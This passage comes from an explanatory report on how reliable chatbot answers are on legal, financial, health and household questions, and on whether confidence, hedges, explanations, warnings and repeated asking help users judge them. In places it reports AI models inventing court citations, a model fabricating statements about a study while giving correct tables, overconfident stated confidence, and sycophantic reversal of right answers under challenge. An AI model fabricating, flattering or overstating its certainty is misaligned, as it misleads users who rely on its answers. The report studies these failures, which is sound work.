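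Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gives more favorable results. In July 2025 the company tested three legal products and ChatGPT with web search on 200 American legal research questions written by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, while lawyers working without AI scored lower. The legal products' main advantage was citing authoritative sources, where they averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT. The open web apparently has enough good text for a model to get the substance right on questions like these.

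The two studies used different questions and definitions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Vals AI also let companies withdraw their products before publication, and it does business with at least one of the participants. It told the products which jurisdiction to search, which someone asking about an eviction notice may not know.

### Rates that expire and rules that stop at a border

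Accurate text can become outdated. In November 2025, Charlotin logged a Colorado filing that relied on a repealed law and a Washington State filing that relied on an overturned decision.

If a fact lasts for an average time *L* and is equally likely to change at any moment, a page of age *a* is still right with probability e<sup>−*a*/*L*</sup>. If the best savings rate lasts two weeks on average, a four-week-old page has a 14% chance of still being right. If a tax allowance lasts five years on average, a page of the same age has about a 98% chance. Allowances also tend to change on announced dates, which makes an outdated figure easier to spot.

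The British consumer organization Which? has tested chatbots on personal finance twice. In September 2025 it put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, as Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. They found that the tools often missed that rules differ between parts of the United Kingdom, particularly on legal questions.

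The second test, apparently from 2026, put 15 of the most searched-for personal finance questions to five tools. In the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), the journalist who ran the test gives accuracy scores from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Experts gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy, so the scores are percentages of the available marks, not of answers that were correct.

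The tools did well when asked how much the state pension is worth and how equity release works (a way for older owners to take money out of their homes). They did badly when asked for the best savings rates, and some recommended accounts that did not exist. The wrong rates could have come from outdated pages, but the tools seem to have guessed at accounts that never existed.

Chatbots also made mistakes by answering for the wrong country. The consumer group Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveler who followed the answer could fail to declare a condition. Much English-language text is American, which may explain the mistake.

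Naming the jurisdiction in a question helps less when the laws of several jurisdictions apply. In the test by Vals AI, scores were on average 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction's law, but there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT's scores did not fall.

### What users can put into words

Users can describe a money question more easily than a strange noise from a boiler, because they can copy most of the relevant facts from a payslip or bank statement. When Which? asked how much a couple could borrow for a house, most of the tools gave general information followed by questions about income and savings.

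A user can also state a precise but incorrect fact. In the 2025 test, Which? asked, "how should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" An Isa is a British account whose interest and gains are tax-free, and the allowance was £20,000. Laughlin describes how ChatGPT and Copilot missed the planted error and suggested ways to invest £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. One question isn't enough to rank the tools, but a shortage of text didn't cause these errors, because the correct allowance appears on many pages.

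Legal situations are harder to describe, because choosing the relevant facts takes some legal knowledge. A tenant who wants a deposit back may not think to mention whether the landlord registered it with a protection scheme. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* adds that people without lawyers often use everyday terms or popular misconceptions, and that a model may base its answer on these. The paper presents this as a likely problem but does not measure how often it happens.

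### Who gains and who notices

When the consumer group Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to paid refund companies alongside the free government tool. Such companies have a reason to publish pages that rank well in searches. The links could have cost the user money, even though they weren't false statements.

In court, by contrast, the opposing side can gain by exposing a false citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

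This protection depends on an opponent who can check. In a November 2025 Connecticut case, the judge fined a lawyer $500 for invented citations and noted that the opponent, who had no lawyer, could not have alerted the court.

Finding errors quickly also keeps bad text from spreading. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling, and both major American legal databases added its full text as if it were real law. They removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library. A wrong tip about wiring a bathroom socket can last much longer, because the socket works and the householder, concluding that the advice was sound, may recommend it on a forum. This mechanism seems plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the others. For example, bad code often fails at once, but models also have far more text to learn from about software than about wiring.

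### Why a model's rank changes with the subject

Subject scores from AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, may not show in which fields answers are reliable. In the first version, of November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

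Models' ranks can change between subjects because the net score depends on both knowledge and guessing. In a hypothetical case, model A guesses wrongly on 80% of the questions it can't answer correctly, and model B on 40%.

| | A right | A wrong | A's net score | B right | B wrong | B's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 70 | 24 | 46 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 40 | 48 | −8 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

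A gets ten more questions right than B in both subjects, but it scores lower than B in the unfamiliar one because it has more chances to guess there. In the real test, GPT-5 got 39% of all questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%, but GPT-5's wrong answers brought its net score down to about −10, compared with 4.8 for Claude.

The scores can't show whether models know more medicine than law, because Artificial Analysis publishes each subject's results on a separate scale, from the worst model to the best. Even the raw scores would partly reflect its choice of questions that models found hard.

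Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads the whole test, but Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* by 64 to 63. Only 45% of that index comes from the law questions in AA-Omniscience, and the rest comes from tests of reasoning, long documents and office work. A one-point lead is therefore almost no help to a tenant deciding which model to ask.

### Five questions compared

The table rates five questions on the six features. An (M) marks a rating that fits measurements on similar questions. Every other rating is an inference.

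| | Good text | Facts change | Depends on place | Easy to put into words | Who gains from a falsehood | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner? | Plenty (M) | Slowly | Little | Mostly, but users may forget another medicine | Hardly anyone | Perhaps only after a bleed |
| How far from my bath must a socket be? | Plenty, from several editions | Every few years | Strongly (M) | Yes | Hardly anyone | Perhaps never |
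| What should it cost to paint my house? | Little | Within months | Strongly | Partly | Firms that want the job | Seldom |
| How much can I pay into an Isa this year? | Plenty (M) | Once a year at most | Only one country | Yes, but users may state a wrong figure (M) | Paid advisers | Months later |
| Has a court ruled on a dispute like mine? | Uneven | With new rulings | Strongly (M) | Hard without legal knowledge | Rarely anyone, and opponents gain by exposing it | Soon, if an opponent checks |

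The marks are based on indirect measurements. The mark for the drug question is based on a perfect score on medical exam questions, and the mark for the socket question on the improvement in answers when questions about a fire code specified Hong Kong. The Isa marks are based on the Which? tests, and the court mark on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions. The painting question has no marks because researchers have measured how much chatbots' price estimates vary, but not how close they are to actual prices.

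Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because one bad feature can be enough to make an answer wrong. The Isa question is rated safe in nearly every column, but two chatbots still failed it when the user gave an incorrect figure.

Labels such as "health" and "the trades" hide most of these differences. The socket and paint questions both belong to the trades, but the socket question is more like the Isa question because an official body publishes the answer, revises it on a known date and applies it within fixed borders. In health, the ibuprofen question has little in common with "Which supplement is best for my joints?", because sellers write much of the text about supplements. Personal finance questions vary in the same way, so a user who gets the right state pension figure from a chatbot has learned very little about whether to trust it on savings rates.

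## Confidence, tone and explanations as signs of reliability

A user who knows that chatbots are better on state pensions than on savings rates still has to judge each answer. Many people go by how sure it sounds, how much it explains and how friendly it is. Such a cue is useful only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones and readers respond to it correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

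A chatbot's stated confidence can mislead in two ways. It may be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low for the chatbot's accuracy. Or it may lack discrimination, meaning it is no higher when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong. In the table, three imaginary chatbots each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and state their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

| | Surer answers | Less sure answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
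|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 80%, 80 right | None | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 at 99%, 68 right | 30 at 90%, 12 right | 96% | 16 points | 0.88 |
| C | 50 at 96%, 48 right | 50 at 64%, 32 right | 80% | 0 | 0.75 |

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all answers. For B it is 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 50, or about 16 points. AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

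Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help a user find its 20 wrong answers. Chatbot B is badly overconfident, but 18 of its 20 errors are among the 30 answers it rates at 90%. A user who had noticed this could check those 30 and mostly trust the rest. But someone with only one answer from B can't know that 90% is a low score for B.

### How well models state their confidence

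Language models asked to rate their confidence as a percentage tend to give a high one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live, based on the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and stated how likely the guess was to be close. When "close" meant within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the real chance was below 10%. Difficulty seems to lower accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so stated confidence is most misleading on hard questions, where users need it most.

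Newer models differ a good deal from one another. In September 2026, Sánchez gave six leading models questions about a folder of financial documents (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence rating of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and it got 83% right.

Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It was right on 95% of the answers it rated at 90% or more, and on 65% of the 20 it rated in the 80s. Based on the four confidence bands Sánchez reports, Fable 5's AUC was about 0.72. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.5 because all its answers fell in the top band, though small differences within that band may have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

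When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about 50% in a provisional regrading, because the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. The test also had only 41 questions, each asked three times.

Results on trivia are better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are imprecise. Rewording the request for a confidence percentage, with the answer unchanged, changed the stated confidence by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across the 80% line.

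Confidence is a weaker sign of correctness on harder or more unusual tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which open conjectures in geometry it could settle, and its predictions had an AUC of 0.71. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so a stated percentage depended more on which model gave it than on whether the answer was correct. A higher percentage is therefore not a good reason to prefer one chatbot's answer to another's.

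Smaller models seem to be worse at this. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90, while one given with 25% confidence adds only 0.06. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

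Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly recent model, at 0.367. In each family, the larger model of a generation scored better. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its score equals Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not only calibration, and many of the questions were unusual, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

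Models also express more confidence in an answer when it is their own than when a user proposes it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when the user had proposed them and as high as 60% when they were the model's own.

Asking a model for a confidence percentage is still useful, preferably for each claim separately. Meyer and colleagues did this with 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek Flash. Average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. Users can reasonably start by checking the claims with the lowest confidence. High confidence is weak evidence that a claim is right, since one of the five contradicted claims had at least 90% confidence.

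### Hedges

Few people ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage, so they usually have only the wording of the answer to judge from. Sadi and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I think" or "might" in the answers of five open models. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

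A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The wording had an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers asked for concise answers, which may have removed some hedges.

Readers respond to hedges. In a 2024 experiment, people used an AI search tool to look up medical questions. Some of its wrong answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and others expressed doubt impersonally (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*). *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports that such uncertainty cues reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers. However, models often leave the doubt out.

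### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information is lost between a model and its reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They used three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They read each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, rather than asking it for a percentage. A chatbot's users don't normally see these probabilities.

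They then showed 122 people the models' answers with their ordinary explanations. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from their explanations.

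In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the answers sounded and how long the explanations were. Answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. The explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

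The length of an answer can also change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. When Sadi and colleagues added a remark such as "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this" to medical questions, the answers became about 45% longer. They did not measure whether the longer answers were more correct. Length has some value where omissions are the main danger, as in health advice, because a longer answer has room for more warnings, but a reader can't tell from length alone whether the right warning is included.

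Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which it did, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Readers' estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, so a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another source to find the right one. When people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

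### Explanations and contradictions

An explanation should help readers catch mistakes because it gives them something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

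| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People often agreed with wrong answers even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

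Readers rated how well the reply justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. An explanation of this kind is an argument for the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it.

These results don't mean that users should prefer answers without explanations. Theta was wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on most questions. If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would give the right answer about 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. The sources in the experiment were also real and relevant, which isn't true of every citation a chatbot gives. (A later section deals with citations.)

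A contradiction inside an explanation was a better sign that the answer was wrong. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at less than half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not.

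So most readers missed or ignored the contradiction, and most wrong explanations contained no contradiction. The study had only three examples, too few to show how often a contradiction means the answer is wrong. Comparing the figures in an explanation with its conclusion is still worthwhile, because it takes no knowledge of the subject.

Precise detail is a poor sign of reliability, since a model can mix accurate and invented details. While Sánchez was preparing his paper, Fable 5 gave him correct tables of results along with three false statements about how the study worked, in much the same tone. He noticed the errors because he had designed the study, and when he challenged the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, but it shows why one correct figure in an answer is not enough evidence that the next sentence is true.

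### Fluency and warmth

Nearly every chatbot answer is fluent, so fluency can't show whether an answer is right. Users still seem to judge chatbots by their surface performance. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problems in a chatbot's answers. Participants often didn't find the problems they expected, and their trust in the chatbot rose afterwards whether or not they had found any. Trying out a chatbot may therefore make users more confident in it without showing them where it fails.

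Warmth is more directly connected with accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training models on replies rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance and informal language, with every fact kept the same, but the models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. This may be because the instructions also called for validating the user's feelings, and a model that learns to validate feelings may start to validate mistaken beliefs.

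The finding compares a model with a warmer version of itself, so it doesn't show that the friendlier of two replies from one chatbot is more likely to be wrong. A pleasant manner also doesn't always make people less careful. Blanchard and colleagues list a quiz experiment in which a chatbot's politeness made people less susceptible to its false answers. Readers can't infer much from warmth alone, but they have reason to be somewhat suspicious when a chatbot reassures them before asking about the problem.

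### Why general warnings do little

Companies often put a notice near the chat box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". To explain what such notices can achieve, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking the answer against another source, which can fail if, for example, someone checks a socket distance on an outdated page. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. They classify all 18 studies in their review table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism.

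Users who trust a model less don't always rely on it less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that marks which claims in a chatbot's answer the source documents don't support. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than when they used a version with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much, partly because checking and rewriting it was hard work and they had limited time.

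In three studies, warnings did little to help people judge which answers to trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In a third, with 400 participants, a permanent disclaimer and two other interventions reduced overreliance in some cases but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

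In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer on health information. In October 2023 they showed 508 German adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitude to chatbots mattered much more.

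Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question that checked this, but excluding those who failed did not change the result. The researchers suggest that the disclaimer was too generic. The information in the chat was also correct, so trusting it less would not have been an improvement.

A general warning, such as the notice above Bunnings' chat box, appears with every answer, so it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones (its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance). If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right and a notice leads people to reject a tenth of its answers at random, on average they reject one wrong answer and nine right ones. Ignoring the notice can be sensible if checking takes time and most answers are right.

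A notice about where the model tends to fail can do better. In the earlier boiler example, a chatbot was right on 99% of common faults and 59% of rare ones, which made up a tenth of the questions. It would make five errors in every 100 answers, about four of them on rare faults. A notice shown only with the ten answers about rare faults would therefore cover most of its errors.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. General education about language models may also help when the error is visible. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that people who had watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to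 rely on self-contradictory answers.

There is still little evidence for targeted warnings. None of the studies in the review compared a risky kind of content with a safer one, so they can't show whether people who learn that chatbots often get savings rates wrong would check a savings rate more carefully than a pension rule.

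## Asking again and asking a second model

Users can roughly gauge a model's internal confidence by asking the same question several times, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers.

### Why guesses vary

A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, based on the probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens. Thousands of pages name Paris as the capital of France, so "Paris" gets nearly all the probability and appears in almost every reply. If the model never learned what error code 47 means on a rare boiler, it may divide the probability between a blocked drain, a failed fan and a faulty sensor, and the reply will then name one of them by chance. This is probably why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

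In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is not. Someone who asked only once would see a precise technical answer either way.

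### Semantic entropy

Simply counting different replies would exaggerate a model's uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* therefore measures variation in meaning, in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
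3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If *p* is the share of the answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The full version weights answers by the probabilities the model assigns them. The version given here only counts the answers, but it works about as well and uses only information that a user can see.

Suppose that seven of ten answers blame a blocked drain, two a failed fan and one a sensor. The entropy is

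−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, *p* is 1 and the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The models dated from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The method also raised false alarms. For example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the grouping step treated them as different answers.

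Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ without contradicting each other. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies into 150 individual claims, turned each claim into questions, and asked those questions several times.

Farquhar and colleagues state that the method can't detect errors that a model has learned consistently from false text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that consistently confident hallucinations are still difficult to identify.

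### Ten identical questions to ChatGPT

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Washington State University, shows how large this blind spot can be. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, ten times with the same prompt. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures and the other columns.

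| | All ten right | All ten wrong | Mixed | Accuracy when all ten agreed | Accuracy when mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2024 | 66.3% | 13.9% | 19.8% | 83% | About half |
| GPT-5 mini, 2025 | 72.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 84% | About half |

Mixed answers to a repeated question were a strong warning, since any one of them was about as reliable as a coin toss. Mesut Cicek recalls in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that some hypotheses got "five true, five false". Agreement was much less informative, raising the chance that an answer was right only from 80% to 84% in 2025. About 70% of that year's wrong answers came from hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong all ten times, so repeating the question would not have exposed them.

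Ten identical wrong answers to a true-or-false question are very unlikely to come from random guessing. A bias towards "true" explains them better, since GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported. A model that nearly always answers "true" will be very consistent even when it is wrong.

Both models are now old, and predicting research findings is an unusual task. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that a published finding may itself be wrong. They recommend repeating important questions but did not test whether people who do so make better decisions.

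### Agreement in newer models

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from the GPT-4.1 family, 2025 models that don't reason before replying. The participants asked each question 50 times. On a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about equally accurate.

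Ding then put 48 of the science questions to three Claude models that do reason internally, ten times each.

| | Wrong when at least 80% of answers agreed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of the questions, more than the other two, yet its most common answer was right on only 58%. With so few questions, the differences between the models are uncertain. Ding also suspects that some of the official answers are mistaken, which would make the models look worse than they are. People rarely ask a chatbot anything this hard, so these percentages don't apply to everyday questions. The test still suggests that reasoning models can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as older ones.

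Agreement was more informative when a question had many possible answers. Ding also used competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. In all six comparisons within the GPT-4.1 family, agreement tracked correctness more closely on these problems than on the four-option questions. Two random guesses match half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when the answer is a three-digit number.

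### Repeating a question in fresh chats

A householder can imitate semantic entropy by asking "What does fault code 47 mean on this boiler?" in several new chats, giving the same make and model each time. They then group the answers by meaning and see whether all of them fall into one group. "The condensate trap is blocked" and "water can't drain from the condensate pipe" belong in the same group, but "the fan has failed" belongs in a different one. For a long answer, it is easier to ask only about the claim that matters most.

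A few chats can miss a guess. With the 7-2-1 split above, the chance that three chats all give the same answer is

0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.35.

Five chats would all give the same answer about 17% of the time. Three matching answers are therefore modest evidence that the model isn't guessing, while one different answer is enough reason to check.

Each chat has to be new because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to keep it. If the chatbot has a memory feature, a temporary chat is safer, since details from old conversations may carry over. Web search can also make the answers look more independent than they are. If every search returns the same outdated manual, the answers may all repeat its errors.

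Rewording the question in a new chat can reveal answers that depend on how it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues suggested this as an extension but did not test it. In the closest test cited here, Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Some of each model's agreement with itself had come from a bias toward certain positions in the list, which repeating the question with the options in the same order would not have revealed.

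A reworded question should keep every relevant detail, since leaving one out could itself change the answer. It also shouldn't reveal the answer the user expects. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of small open models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sometimes naming an alternative answer and sometimes not. Naming one made the models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give it. "What does code 47 mean?" is therefore a better test than "Code 47 means a blocked drain, right?"

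### Why "are you sure?" is a weaker test

Asking "are you sure?" in the same chat is quicker, but two things unrelated to the facts then influence the reply. Having the first answer in the chat makes the model less likely to change it, while the user's doubt makes the model more likely to do so.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how a model's first answer and another model's advice affect whether it changes its answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then usually told it what another model had supposedly answered. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when the researchers had hidden it. It also gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice, and more than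 the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

The best-known experiment on the question itself is from 2023. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. After a bare "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 24.8% of their right answers and 36.4% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by about 8 points. (The often-quoted figure of 46% is an average over five challenges, one of them from a user claiming a PhD.)

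Suppose a model with those rates gets 80 of 100 questions right. If the user asked "are you sure?" after each answer, the model would abandon about 20 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The first answer would be right in 73% of the cases where the model changed it and 83% of the cases where it didn't. Both figures are close to the original 80%, so the user learns little from asking.

A blunter challenge did more harm in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When told "I think that's wrong," it abandoned 71 of those correct answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. A neutral request to answer again corrected none of the wrong answers.

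Newer models differ widely in how they respond to being challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged 11 recent models, most of them with reasoning turned off. On arithmetic problems, when the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often, by about 17 points.

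Written working explains much of the contrast. Under most of the polite challenges, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, and those replies usually reached the right answer. Most of Haiku 4.5's reversals came without any working. If a chatbot changes its answer to an arithmetic question, the user can look for a new calculation and check it, because an apology followed by a different number is poor evidence that either number is right.

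Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, how much a model yielded to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to a plain challenge. A chatbot that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when the user suggests a different one.

### What a second model adds

A second model can expose a mistake that the first one repeats every time, provided that the second doesn't share it. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistake:

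chance that an agreed answer is right = both right ÷ (both right + both give the same wrong answer).

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05, so both give the same wrong answer with probability 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.64 ÷ 0.65, or about 98.5%.

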